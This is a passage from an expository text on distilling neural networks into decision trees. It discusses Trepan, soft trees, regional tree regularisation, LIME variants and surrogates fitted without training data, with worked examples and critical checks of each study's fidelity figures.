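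A node becomes a leaf when the network gives nearly all the inputs there the same answer. In the experiments, Trepan kept adding inputs at a node until there was less than a 5 per cent chance that the most common answer made up less than 95 per cent of the answers there. The tree also stopped growing once it had 15 splits.

Craven and Shavlik tested Trepan on the diagnosis of heart disease, on two tasks with DNA sequences and on the voting records of members of Congress. The table compares its trees with the networks and with C4.5, a standard program that grew trees from the true labels:

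| Task | Network accuracy | Trepan accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | Trepan fidelity | Splits, Trepan | Splits, C4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 11.8 | 17.5 |
| Promoters (DNA) | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 9.2 | 11.2 |
| Protein coding (DNA) | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.0 | 155.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.1 |

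On every task, Trepan was more accurate than C4.5 and less accurate than the network, although its advantage over C4.5 on promoters was not statistically significant. The *m*-of-*n* splits alone do not explain the advantage, because Craven and Shavlik's program for learning *m*-of-*n* trees from the true labels was less accurate than Trepan on all four tasks. The extra accuracy must come largely from the network's answers and the invented inputs. The heart-disease data covered only 303 patients, so even at the first split more than 700 of the 1,000 cases used were invented. The tree still agreed with the network on 94.1 per cent of held-out real patients.

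Craven and Shavlik did not report the baseline needed to interpret their fidelity figures, which is how often the network agrees with a tree that was not trained to imitate it. Two accurate models agree often even if neither has learned from the other, because they agree on every case that both get right. On protein coding, the network and the C4.5 tree must have agreed on at least 84.4 per cent of cases (94.1 + 90.3 − 100). Trepan's 92.4 per cent is at most 8 points higher. The networks were also very small, with a single layer of at most 40 hidden units.

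A count of eleven splits also understates how much there is to read, because each *m*-of-*n* split contains several conditions. The protein-coding trees had 10 splits with a total of 36 conditions. Renard, Woloszko and colleagues (2019), in *Concept Tree*, point out that a reader has to keep every combination in mind. A "3 of 5" split, for example, is true if any of ten sets of three conditions is met. They changed Trepan so that each split could use only variables from one group, such as the labour market or housing. They tested it on 134 monthly indicators of the US economy, using it to explain a random forest that predicted whether unemployment had fallen.

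With up to three conditions per split, the grouped trees had a fidelity of 75 or 76 per cent, against 72 per cent for plain Trepan. This difference means little, because chance alone can produce a gap of 9 points here. When every split has only one condition, the grouping rule has no effect, since the best condition in the best group is also the best condition overall. All the methods should then grow the same tree, apart from chance, but their reported fidelities were 65, 71 and 74 per cent. The claim that the grouped trees are easier to read is plausible but rests on the judgement of economists.

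### Classes or probabilities

If the network gives one applicant a 51 per cent chance of default and another 99 per cent, both go down as "default" when the developer records only classes. Probabilities preserve the difference, and this can help the program choose a better split. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of applicant:

| High debt? | Low income? | Network's probability of default | Class |
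|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.02 | repay |
| no | yes | 0.10 | repay |
| yes | no | 0.48 | repay |
| yes | yes | 0.95 | default |

Judged by classes, debt and income are equally good splits, because each gives one branch where everyone repays and one with an even mix of repayment and default. Judged by probabilities, debt is better, because the probabilities vary much less within its branches. Their squared distances from the branch averages add up to 0.11, against 0.47 for income. If the mixed branch predicts default, each split makes one error, which falls on the 0.48 group for debt, where the network was almost undecided, and on the 0.10 group for income.

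Liu, Wang and Matwin (2018), in *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation*, used the network's raw scores instead of its probabilities, since tiny probabilities have almost no effect on training. Each leaf of their trees stores an average score for every class, and the tree predicts the class with the highest one. They distilled a network that recognises handwritten digits and another that predicts the outcome of Connect-4 games from a board position. For comparison, they trained trees of the same depth on the true labels with two standard ways of choosing splits. The table gives accuracy, with the better of the two ordinary trees:

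| Depth | Digits, distilled | Digits, true labels | Connect-4, distilled | Connect-4, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 71.2% | 68.5% | 69.4% | 68.4% |
| 8 | 81.3% | 80.1% | 70.7% | 67.5% |
| 10 | 86.6% | 84.5% | 73.4% | 70.4% |
| **Network** | **99.3%** | | **86.6%** | |

Liu and colleagues report a gain of about 1 to 5 points, but that range includes comparisons with the weaker ordinary tree. Compared with the better one, the gain is at most about 3 points. The experiment also can't show how much of the gain comes from using the network's scores instead of its predicted classes, because they didn't train a tree on those classes. Such a tree might gain just as much, since a good network smooths over errors and oddities in the labels.

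Even the deepest of these trees describes its network poorly. At depth 10, the digit tree's fidelity can be at most 87.3 per cent, because its accuracy is 12.7 points below the network's. The Connect-4 trees are weaker than they look, because the first player wins in 65.8 per cent of the positions. A single-leaf tree that always predicted a first-player win would be right almost as often as the tree of depth 6.

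Fitting the tree to probabilities also has a drawback, because a split may be spent on separating applicants at 0.02 from applicants at 0.30, although the lender approves both. Someone who needs to reproduce only the decisions, using a tree with very few leaves, should fit one tree to the probabilities and another to the decisions, then compare their fidelity.

### When the training data are missing

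An outside auditor who can run the network but has no access to the lender's records could invent the inputs, though this can work very badly. Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining neural networks without access to training data*, give an example using a network that predicts whether credit-card clients in Taiwan will default. They drew random values for the 23 features, ran the network on them and fitted a tree to its predictions. The tree's fidelity on these invented clients was 82.7 per cent.

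The tree first split on the amount of a single past payment. If that payment was above 373,000, the tree predicted "no default" whatever the client's payment history. Only 6 of the 30,000 real clients had made such a payment. Of the rest, 29,928 ended up in one leaf that predicted default. The tree's fidelity on real clients was 25.3 per cent.

The tree's split at 373,000 separated many of the network's answers for the invented clients, because large payments were common among them. An auditor who had only those clients would see a fidelity of 82.7 per cent and a sensible-sounding rule, and could not detect the problem. More queries would not help, since Marton and colleagues found that fidelity stopped rising after 10,000 invented inputs. A few hundred real applications would be enough to expose such a tree, even without any record of who repaid, because the auditor could measure fidelity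 on them and count how many reach each leaf.

Marton and colleagues propose a method that needs no queries but does require access to the network's parameters. They trained many networks on synthetic data, then trained a further network, the I-Net, to convert a network's parameters directly into a tree. Across eight datasets, the I-Net's trees had an average fidelity of 86.2 per cent on real data, compared with 73.2 per cent for trees built using the best of three ways of inventing inputs.

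On the credit-card data, the I-Net's tree had a fidelity of 75.8 per cent, and its first split, on whether the previous month's payment was less than three months late, is far more sensible. But the failed tree predicted default for almost everyone and matched the network's prediction 25.3 per cent of the time, so the network must predict "no default" for about three quarters of clients. A single leaf that always predicts "no default" would therefore have a fidelity of about 75 per cent. The I-Net's tree avoids the false rule, but its fidelity is barely higher than that leaf's.

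### Size and fidelity

There are several ways to measure a tree's size. The number of leaves is the number of separate rules in the tree. The depth is the largest number of tests any input can require. The average path length is the mean number of tests per input, so it depends on which inputs are common. The lender's small tree has three leaves and a depth of 2. Applicants with debts of £15,000 or less need one test and the rest need two, so if 60 per cent of applicants are in the first group, the average path length is 1.4.

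*Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* (2019) uses average path length as a penalty while training the network, so that a small tree can imitate the network more easily. The trees distilled from these networks had an average fidelity of 89 per cent. A heavier penalty can bring fidelity close to 100 per cent, but it makes the network less accurate.

A tree's depth and its number of leaves can give very different impressions of how easy it is to understand. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), trees limited to a depth of 15 had about 1,801 leaves, and those limited to 20 had about 4,201. With a depth limit of 15, a person can check a single decision by following one path of at most 15 tests, but would have to read about 1,801 rules to understand the whole policy. Path length is therefore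 the relevant measure for a local explanation, and the number of leaves is the relevant measure for a global one.

The number of leaves a tree needs depends on the shape of the boundary between the network's answers. Each ordinary split compares one feature with one threshold, so a tree can only divide the inputs into rectangular blocks. Suppose a network has two inputs between 0 and 1 and outputs yes when $x_1 + x_2 > 1$. The boundary is a diagonal line, which the tree has to approximate with a staircase.

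With two leaves, the best the tree can do is split at $x_1 = 0.5$ and say yes on the right. It then disagrees with the network in two triangles, each with an area of 1/8, so its fidelity is 75 per cent. With four leaves, it can split at $x_2 = 0.5$, then at $x_1 = 0.25$ in the upper half and at $x_1 = 0.75$ in the lower half. That leaves four triangles whose short sides are a quarter long. In general, a staircase with $n$ leaves leaves $n$ triangles with short sides of $1/n$:

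$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - n \cdot \frac{1}{2n^2} = 1 - \frac{1}{2n}$$

| Leaves | 2 | 4 | 10 | 50 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fidelity** | 75% | 87.5% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |

Halving the remaining error always requires twice as many leaves, and no finite tree of this kind matches the network exactly. The larger trees are also misleading. In a rule such as "yes if $x_2$ is above 0.5 and $x_1$ is above 0.25", the value 0.25 is only the position of a step, but it looks significant.

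Parity is much harder to distil into a tree. Suppose the input is 20 yes-or-no answers and the network outputs yes when the number of yeses is odd. Changing any one answer changes the output, so a path that skips even one question leads to a leaf where half the inputs get each output. To match the network exactly, the tree must test all 20 answers on every path, which takes $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 leaves. A tree that tests only 19 answers on every path still has 524,288 leaves, but its fidelity is 50 per cent, the same as a coin toss.

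### A better feature

Both examples need only one split if the tree is given the right feature, but it is hard to know which feature to supply. For one example the tree could test $x_1 + x_2$, splitting at 1, and for the other it could test whether the number of yeses is odd.

Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub (2026), in *On the Limits of Interpretable Machine Learning in Quintic Root Classification*, studied this with polynomials, for which mathematicians already know many of the right features. A quadratic $ax^2 + bx + c$ has real roots when $b^2 \geq 4ac$. This boundary is a curved surface in the three coefficients, so a tree that splits on them can only approximate it in steps. Trees given the ratio $b^2/(ac)$ classified every quadratic correctly, with thresholds near 4. A single split at 4 is enough when $a$ and $c$ have the same sign. A complete tree also needs a split at 0, because when the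 signs differ the ratio is negative and the roots are always real. A similar ratio for cubics produced a threshold of 3.999, close to the exact value of 4.

These trees learned from the true answers, so they show how much a feature can help a tree but not how well the tree describes a network. Networks trained on the raw coefficients of quartics (polynomials of degree four) fell from 95.4 to 83.1 per cent accuracy when the coefficients were up to ten times larger than in training, while trees given the exact mathematical features stayed at 100 per cent. On those larger polynomials, such a tree would disagree with the network wherever it was wrong, so the tree would be only a mediocre surrogate for the network.

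For quintics, of degree five, the task was to tell whether a polynomial has one, three or five real roots. The most useful feature that Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub tried, called Crit8, takes the polynomial's value at each turning point, from left to right, and counts how often the sign changes. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the three classes, so guessing would score 33 per cent:

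| Model | Raw coefficients | With Crit8 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 84.3% | 89.9% |
| Decision tree | 59.9% | 84.2% |

They also trained a network on 63 features, including Crit8, and distilled it into a tree. The tree's fidelity to the network was 98.9 per cent, and Crit8 accounted for 97.5 per cent of the tree's feature importance. The tree's main rule was to predict one real root when there were no sign changes, three when there was one sign change, and five when there were two or more.

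This rule is easy to read but incorrect. The polynomial $3x^5 - 65x^3 + 540x$ has turning points at −3, −2, 2 and 3. Its value is negative at the first two and positive at the last two, so the rule counts one sign change and predicts three real roots. The curve crosses zero only once, at $x = 0$. Crit8 leaves out the signs at the far left and far right of the curve. Because the curve can cross zero at most once between neighbouring turning points, including those signs would make the number of sign changes equal the number of real roots, except when the curve touches zero without crossing it. A tree would then need only two splits. The tree fell short because this feature is incomplete, not because quintics lack a general solution formula like the one for quadratics.

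The distilled tree also describes a network that received Crit8 as an input, so it is not evidence that the network trained on raw coefficients had found something similar, as Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub suggest it may have. Some of their other figures are hard to explain. A tree whose features included counts from Sturm's theorem, which gives the exact number of real roots, reached only 62.1 per cent. The program probably computed those counts incorrectly, so the comparison between sets of features deserves some caution.

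### Greedy and optimal trees

Low fidelity can also result from a poor search. Ordinary tree-building programs are greedy, meaning they choose the split that looks best at each step and never revisit it. This does little harm on the diagonal boundary. A greedy program that uses the Gini index, a common measure of how mixed the branches are, correctly puts its first split at 0.5 but places the next two slightly off. Its four-leaf tree has a fidelity of 86.6 per cent, when 87.5 per cent is possible.

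A network that computes the parity of two yes-or-no answers is the opposite extreme. A tree with four leaves can match it perfectly, but a first split on either answer leaves both branches evenly mixed. Because neither split improves the fit, a greedy program may stop at once, with a fidelity of 50 per cent. If the data contain irrelevant features, one of them will probably look slightly better by chance, and the program will split on that instead.

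An optimal tree performs best on the developer's inputs among all trees within a size limit. Vidal and Ferry report that several studies found optimal trees a few percentage points more accurate than greedy ones on new data. Those trees were trained on true labels, but the same solvers could use a network's outputs instead. The gain in fidelity might be larger or smaller than that gain in accuracy. A network always gives the same output for the same input, and a developer can collect as many outputs as needed, so an optimal tree has less noise to fit. But the additional outputs also help a greedy tree.

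Optimal search can also show a developer whether a tree's fidelity is limited by its depth and features. If a greedy tree of depth 3 has a fidelity of 80 per cent, the developer can't tell whether a better tree of that depth exists. But if an optimal tree also reaches only 80 per cent on the inputs used to fit it, no other tree of depth 3 with the same features can do better on those inputs, so the developer knows to look for a better feature or accept a larger tree.

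The drawback is computation, because many solvers slow down sharply as the number of features and possible thresholds grows, and a feature such as income can have thousands of thresholds. Vidal and Ferry describe a compromise called SPLIT, which optimises the upper levels of the tree and grows the rest greedily. It produces nearly optimal trees in far less time. There are also ways to improve on CART, the standard greedy program, besides choosing splits differently. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) reports higher fidelity than CART on every problem tested, and at every tree size in the comparisons that varied size.

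All these methods use only the network's outputs. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) also uses its hidden units. It assumes that the network has learned something equivalent to a tree, and that a weighted sum of the hidden units can show whether an input follows any given path from the root. Under these assumptions, it proves that an algorithm can recover the tree in polynomial time, which is faster than any known method that relies on data or queries alone. The second assumption is a hypothesis about real networks. If a network has learned a diagonal boundary instead of a tree, a faster search will still produce a tree that approximates the boundary in steps.

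## Other trees for networks that one small tree fits badly

Some networks need a tree with hundreds of leaves, even with more data or a better search. On handwritten digits, the ordinary distilled tree of depth 10 described above could match its network's output on at most 87.3 per cent of images. A developer who needs a closer fit can use a different kind of split, build the tree from features inside the network, retrain the network so that a small tree fits it, or explain only some of its decisions.

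### Soft trees

In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton replaced yes-or-no splits with gradual ones. Each node has a weight for every input and sends an input $x$ to the right with probability

$$p_i(x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(w_i \cdot x + b_i)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

The weights $w_i$ form the node's filter and $b_i$ is a constant. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and a larger β makes the split more like a yes-or-no test.

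Suppose the lender uses one such node, with income and debt in units of £10,000, weights of 6 for debt and −4 for income, a constant of 2 and β = 1. The applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £20,000 goes right, to refusal, with probability σ(2) = 0.88. Someone with the same income who owes £16,000 goes right with probability σ(−0.4) = 0.40, so approval is more likely. The lender's small tree gave the wrong answer for this second applicant. If each applicant takes the likelier branch, the node matches the network's decision for everyone who earns at least £20,000, because it can represent a slanted boundary without approximating it in steps.

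Each leaf stores a fixed probability for every class. The chance of reaching a leaf is the product of the branch probabilities on its path. Write $P^\ell(x)$ for that chance, $Q^\ell_k$ for the probability that leaf $\ell$ gives class *k*, and $T_k$ for the target probability. The training loss is

$$L(x) = -\sum_{\ell} P^\ell(x) \sum_k T_k \log Q^\ell_k$$

A leaf adds a large loss when the input is likely to reach it and it gives the target class a low probability. (The formula in the paper takes the logarithm of a negative number, so this version follows the description in words.)

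The developer chooses the tree's size, and gradient descent then adjusts all the nodes and leaves together. Some nodes can get stuck sending nearly every input down the same branch. Frosst and Hinton therefore added a penalty for using the two branches unequally. They halved the penalty at each level down because an uneven split may be appropriate deeper in the tree.

They trained one soft tree on the true labels and another on a mixture of the true labels and a network's predictions. The trees had a depth of 8, or 9 for the letters. The table gives accuracy:

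| Task | Soft tree, true labels only | Soft tree, with network's predictions | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Connect-4 | 78.63% | 80.60% | – |
| Capital letters | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% (ensemble) |

Distillation closed about half the gap between the tree and the network on digits. Liu and colleagues' ordinary distilled tree of the same depth reached only 81.3 per cent.

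As with the earlier trees, these accuracies also set limits on fidelity. For the distilled digit tree, fidelity is between 95.97 per cent (96.76 + 99.21 − 100) and 97.55 per cent (100 minus the gap in accuracy). The tree trained only on true labels has a fidelity of at most 95.24 per cent, so distillation did bring the tree closer to the network. For the letters, fidelity is between 76.9 and 85.1 per cent, which is too low to rely on the tree as a description of the ensemble.

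It is less clear whether anyone can read a soft tree. A digit image has 784 pixels, so a path through eight nodes involves 6,272 weights. A reader can view each node's filter as a picture, and some of the pictures make sense. In a smaller tree of depth 4, one node only had to separate 3s from 8s, and its filter responded to ink in the two places where the ends of a 3 would join to make an 8. In the Connect-4 tree, the first filter separated games with pieces at the edges of the board from games with pieces in the centre.

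Both examples involve spatial inputs, and the node in the digit example makes an unusually simple distinction. A node near the top of the tree separates mixed groups of digits, which may share no visible feature. The letter data are numerical measurements, so a picture of the filter would not help there.

A soft node uses the same calculation as a hidden unit in a network's first layer, a weighted sum followed by a smooth curve. To learn why an image took the right branch at a node, a reader has to multiply each pixel by its weight and see which products were large. The reader is therefore interpreting units again, which using a tree was meant to avoid. The tree is still easier to follow than the network, because each path has only eight of these units and they all work directly on the image.

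The path can also make the choice of leaf seem more certain than it is. Frosst and Hinton take the prediction from the leaf with the highest probability and explain it by the path to that leaf. If an image follows the path with a probability of 0.9 at each of eight nodes, it reaches the leaf with a probability of only 0.43. Averaging over all the leaves makes the tree slightly more accurate, but the explanation then involves all 255 nodes.

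A logic network uses many simple steps instead of a few complicated ones. Its first layer turns each input number into a yes-or-no answer. Each later unit applies an operation such as AND or OR to two earlier answers, and the last layer counts the votes for each class. In *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, Suh and Jha (2026) used an ordinary network's predictions to train logic networks on 20 tabular datasets. Accuracy improved by up to 15 per cent, depending on the dataset. Some of the logic networks became more accurate than their teachers, which is a reason to use them instead of the teachers, but it doesn't show that they reproduce the teachers' behaviour faithfully.

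### Trees over the network's own features

Pixels are poor features for a readable tree, and an image network already computes better ones. In *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019) built trees from filters that respond to parts of an animal, such as the head or the feet. Most filters in an ordinary network respond to a mixture of parts and textures, so they first added a training penalty that pushes each filter in the top layers to respond to one part in one place, and retrained the network to recognise a single kind of animal. They then matched each filter to a body part, by hand for one dataset and by its position in the images for two others.

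For each photograph of the animal, a program computes the gradient of the score with respect to each filter. The tree starts with one leaf per photograph, which stores those gradients. The program then merges groups two at a time, choosing merges that keep the tree good at recognising the animal, and gives each merged group one shared set of weights over a smaller selection of filters. The nodes near the top represent a few broad patterns, such as standing birds of various species, and the leaves at the bottom represent single photographs. The explanation of a photograph lists how much each part added to the score. In one example, a head filter contributed 2.32 per cent and a feet filter 0.72 per cent.

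This tree organises explanations of the network's outputs. To place a new photograph in the tree, the program first runs the network to get the photograph's gradients, then compares them with the weights on each branch. The tree therefore cannot replace the network, and it has no tests for a person to follow.

The next table shows what happens at different levels of the trees for VGG-16, averaged over 30 kinds of animal. The third column measures how closely a node's filter contributions match those for the individual photograph, from 0 to 1:

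| Level | Average number of nodes | Match with filter contributions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 4.8 | 0.23 | 94.4% |
| 10th | 69.1 | 0.36 | 88.7% |
| 100th | 402.1 | 0.65 | 88.7% |
| Leaves | one per photograph | 1.00 | 87.8% |
| **Network** | | | **96.7%** |

The few patterns that a person could study match the contributions badly, and a good match takes hundreds. The perfect score at the leaves is automatic because each leaf stores its own photograph's gradients. Accuracy falls further down the tree because the method looks for patterns among photographs of the animal and makes little use of what distinguishes them from other photographs.

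The match is also measured against gradient times activation, which can misstate a filter's effect. Zhang and colleagues therefore removed the filters for each part of a bird and compared the change in score with the tree's estimate. At the tree's second level, the average error was 1.3 per cent of the score. That is encouraging, though overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in their formula as printed.

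Neural-backed decision trees, which Wan, Dunlap and colleagues introduced in 2021, put the tree at the end of the network instead. A network's last layer has a list of weights for each class, and a program groups classes with similar lists, so cats and dogs might share a branch. At each node, the tree compares the activations just before the last layer with the average weights of the classes on each side, and follows the closer match. The reader can see the order in which the tree narrows down the classes, but has to guess what distinguishes the two sides of a split from the classes on each side. That guess needs its own test, just as a description of a hidden unit does.

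### Recovering a tree from the hidden units

The algorithm in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, by Enric Boix-Adserà, uses the hidden units to recover a tree that the network has already learned. For the lender's form of yes-or-no questions, the search begins with paths of one condition, such as "has missed a payment". For each path, the algorithm fits a linear probe, a weighted sum of the hidden units that should equal 1 when all the path's conditions hold and 0 otherwise. If the probe works, the algorithm keeps the path and extends it with every possible further condition, such as "has no savings". Otherwise, it drops the path. Finally, it combines the surviving paths into the tree that agrees best with the network.

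Dropping paths early avoids most of the computation. A form with 100 questions allows about 2.5 billion paths of up to five conditions. Boix-Adserà proves that probes with weights of bounded size can detect only a limited number of these paths, which also limits how many the search has to keep.

The guarantee requires yes-or-no inputs, in addition to the earlier assumptions that the network computes a tree and that probes can detect its paths. The running time stays manageable if all combinations of answers are equally likely, but for other distributions the bound on it grows exponentially with the tree's depth. The exponential bound applies to real applicants, because someone who has missed a payment is less likely to have savings.

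Boix-Adserà tested the algorithm on networks that had learned random trees with 100 inputs and depths from 2 to 5. At depth 5, when the search kept the 1,000 best paths at each level, all five recovered trees were right on at least 97 per cent of inputs. That search needed about 539,000 probes, or 0.02 per cent of the possible ones. When the search kept only ten paths per level, the trees were right on 69 to 81 per cent of inputs.

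Every network in this experiment learned from data generated by a small tree. The results show that probes can find the tree's paths when a network contains a small tree, but they don't show how often networks trained on real data contain one. The lender's network does not contain one, because its boundary is slanted.

The recovered tree has ordinary splits and is as easy to read as any other tree of its size. It may not describe the network's internal steps, even though the hidden units helped to find it. A probe shows only that the hidden units contain information about a path, and later layers may not use that information. Checking whether they do requires intervening on the units.

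### Training the network to suit a tree

A developer who has not finished training can push the network towards behaviour that a small tree can imitate. The trees with an average fidelity of 89 per cent, mentioned earlier as an example of penalising path length, come from this approach. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*, minimise

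$$\sum_n \mathcal{L}\big(y_n, f(x_n; \theta)\big) + \lambda\, \Omega(\theta)$$

where θ stands for the network's weights, the first term measures its errors, Ω is the average path length of a tree fitted to its current answers, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Gradient descent cannot use Ω directly, because fitting a tree involves discrete choices and so gives no gradient. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second, small network to predict the path length from the first network's weights, and use the gradient of that prediction. The predictor worked reliably only after they gave it extra examples, pruned the trees and removed the randomness from the tree-fitting program.

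Penalising one tree for all inputs can make the network's decision boundary too simple where it needs detail. The regional version fits a separate tree in each of several regions, such as patients with mild, moderate and severe illness. Wu and colleagues penalise only the region with the longest average path, or in the final version the few regions with the longest, because penalising the sum of the path lengths could oversimplify regions that are already simple. If two regions have average path lengths of 6 and 2, cutting the second to 0 reduces the sum as much as cutting the first to 4, but the second region's tree then gives everyone the same answer.

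They compared the penalties on an artificial problem with five regions, 250 noisy training points and 5,000 test points:

| Penalty | Accuracy | Average path length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 17.9 |
| One tree for all inputs | 84.5% | 6.3 |
| Sum over regions | 91.7% | 10.1 |
| Most complex regions | 93.1% | 8.2 |

The test favours regional penalties because the problem has a different boundary in each region. Regional penalties also gave better predictions than a global penalty on four standard datasets and two medical ones when the trees had short paths.

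Across the six datasets, average fidelity ranged from 87.6 to 91.0 per cent. Wu and colleagues do not aim for 100 per cent, because they want the network to differ from the tree on difficult cases. In roughly one case in ten, the tree predicts a different answer and so cannot explain the network's, and those may be just the cases that someone would ask about.

A more basic objection is that the tree explains the retrained network, not the original. If the lender retrains its network with the penalty, the new network may reject different applicants. Even a perfect tree for the new network would not explain why the old one rejected someone last year. The method therefore suits a system still in development, or one whose owner is willing to replace it. If the retrained network makes the decisions, its tree is a legitimate explanation of them. The same limit applies to the retrained image networks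 of Zhang and colleagues.

Even then, the lender should check what it gains by keeping the network. With very heavy penalties, Wu and colleagues' networks performed about as well as separate trees trained directly for each region. In that case, the trees could make the decisions themselves instead of approximating a network.

A reader of regional trees must also know which region a case belongs to. For intensive care, doctors helped define the regions by severity of illness and type of ward, so other doctors would know which tree to use. Wu and colleagues call such recognisable categories essential. But for the four standard datasets, a clustering program chose the regions, so a reader would have to run the program to find the right tree.

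### Smaller coverage

Regional trees depend on a wider trade-off between size, fidelity and coverage, which is the share of inputs for which an explanation is meant to hold. The network with the diagonal boundary, which outputs yes when $x_1 + x_2 > 1$, makes the trade-off easy to calculate:

| Inputs covered | Coverage | Leaves | Fidelity within the covered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 2 | 75% |
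| Both inputs below 0.5 | 25% | 1 | 100% |
| First input below 0.5, second above | 25% | 2 | 75% |

In the second row, a single leaf matches the network perfectly because the network always gives the same output in that region. In the last row, the boundary crosses the region from corner to corner, so a two-leaf tree does no better than it did on all the inputs. Reducing coverage makes a tree simpler only where the network's behaviour is simpler. Explaining all the cases requires reading every region's tree, and together these trees may have at least as many leaves as one large tree.

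### Local trees for one decision

LIME, a method from 2016, fits a simple model around a single case. The first step is to make many copies of the case with slightly altered features. A program then runs the network on each copy, gives more weight to copies close to the original, and fits a simple model to the weighted results. With $x$ for the original case, $x_j$ for its copies, $f$ for the network and $g$ for the local model, the program minimises

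$$\sum_j \pi_j\,\big(f(x_j) - g(x_j)\big)^2, \qquad \pi_j = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x_j\rVert^2}{r^2}\right)$$

plus, usually, a penalty for complexity. The width $r$ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. Here are four altered copies of the applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £20,000, with two choices of width:

| Income | Debt | Network's score | Weight, r = £5,000 | Weight, r = £20,000 |
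|---|---|---|---|---|
| £30,000 | £18,000 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| £32,000 | £16,000 | −1.2 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| £28,000 | £21,000 | 3.4 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| £40,000 | £10,000 | −2.0 | 0.0003 | 0.61 |

With the smaller width, the fourth copy has almost no effect on the tree. With the larger width, the tree has to fit someone whose income and debt are very different from hers. The choice should depend on her question. If she wants to know how much debt to pay off, the copies can differ from her only in debt, and the tree needs only one split, at the network's true threshold of about £16,700.

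The threshold is right only for someone who earns £30,000. A neighbourhood defined by gradually falling weights has no boundary, so another applicant cannot tell whether the explanation also applies to her. Wu and colleagues make this objection to local explanations in general, and it is their main reason for using regions with stated limits.

Standard LIME explains one class at a time, so its explanations of different classes can conflict. Suppose the lender's network gives probabilities for approval, refusal and referral to a human. Separate local trees for refusal and referral may test different features, and for the same copy they may predict 0.7 and 0.6, which cannot both be right because they sum to more than 1. *LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) fits a single tree to all the classes at once. Each leaf stores the average probability of every class over the copies that reach it, so the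 values in a leaf always sum to 1. The reader can see from one tree, for example, that paying off debt moves probability from refusal to referral but hardly affects approval.

The shared tree must choose splits that suit all the classes together, so it may fit any one of them less closely than a separate tree of the same size would. Sokol and Flach claim that their tree can match the network perfectly under certain conditions. For example, if copies of a photograph differ only in which of five segments are hidden, there are only 32 different copies, and a tree with 32 leaves can store the network's answer for each. With 20 segments, the same approach takes more than a million leaves. In both cases, the perfect match is guaranteed only for these copies, not for other photographs.

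### A neural decision tree as the local model

A smaller neighbourhood often helps a linear model more than a tree, because smooth functions are nearly linear over small regions. Suppose the network's output is $x_1 + x_2$ and the copies are spread evenly over a square. A linear formula fits perfectly, while a tree that splits once on each input has four leaves and an R squared of 0.75. Shrinking the square doesn't change the 0.75, because the variation in the output and the tree's errors shrink in the same proportion. A local tree may therefore still need many splits where a linear formula needs one weight per feature.

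In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) tried to combine the strengths of both. They first fitted an ordinary tree to the weighted copies and converted it into a small network. The first hidden layer has a unit for each split, the second has a unit for each leaf, and the output combines the leaves' values. They then replaced the yes-or-no thresholds with smooth curves and adjusted the whole model by gradient descent to follow the original network more closely.

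They tested the method on eight datasets, each time explaining a network with four hidden layers. The table gives R squared between the local model and the network for half of the datasets:

| Dataset | Linear model | Ordinary tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Ames housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |
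| Handwritten digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |

The neural decision tree fitted better than the ordinary tree on all eight datasets. The largest gain was on diabetes, from 0.562 to 0.920, but a linear model reached 0.886 there, so most of that gain comes from using the ordinary tree as an unsuitable baseline. On Ames housing, the linear model fitted better than both trees. The clearest case for a neural decision tree is a dataset such as the digits, where both simpler models fit badly, but even there it leaves more than 40 per cent of the variation unexplained.

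The neural version of a tree is less readable. In an ordinary tree, a split has the same effect whether a feature is just above its threshold or far above it. The neural version uses $\tanh(\gamma(x - t))$, which rises smoothly from −1 to 1 as the feature $x$ passes the threshold $t$. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos set γ to 1. For a feature scaled to between 0 and 1, a value of 0.6 against a threshold of 0.5 initially gives 0.10, where a yes-or-no split would give 1. Training can sharpen the split by increasing its weight. Otherwise, several leaves contribute to the prediction at once.

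Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that soft splits do not obscure the explanation, because a reader can still trace a path to a leaf and extract its rule. That is true only if the leaf supplies most of the output, which a developer should check for each case by comparing the prediction with the leaf's value. If the two differ much, the rule describes the ordinary tree as it was before the program altered it.

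The explanations can also change between runs. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos repeated the process with different random copies and scored how well the resulting lists of feature importance agreed, where 1 means that the features always had the same relative importance. On the digits, the score was 0.98 for linear models, 0.96 for ordinary trees and 0.82 for neural decision trees. The drop was small on most other datasets. They suggest that more variation can raise the chance of finding a faithful explanation, but an applicant who receives the result of only one run doesn't benefit from this. Averaging several runs or reporting how much they differ would be more useful to her.

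### What the reader has to learn

The extra fidelity or simplicity comes with something new for the reader to understand:

| Remedy | What it gains | What the reader must now understand |
|---|---|---|
| Soft tree | Slanted boundaries and a closer fit at the same depth | A filter over all the inputs at each node, and how likely the chosen path was |
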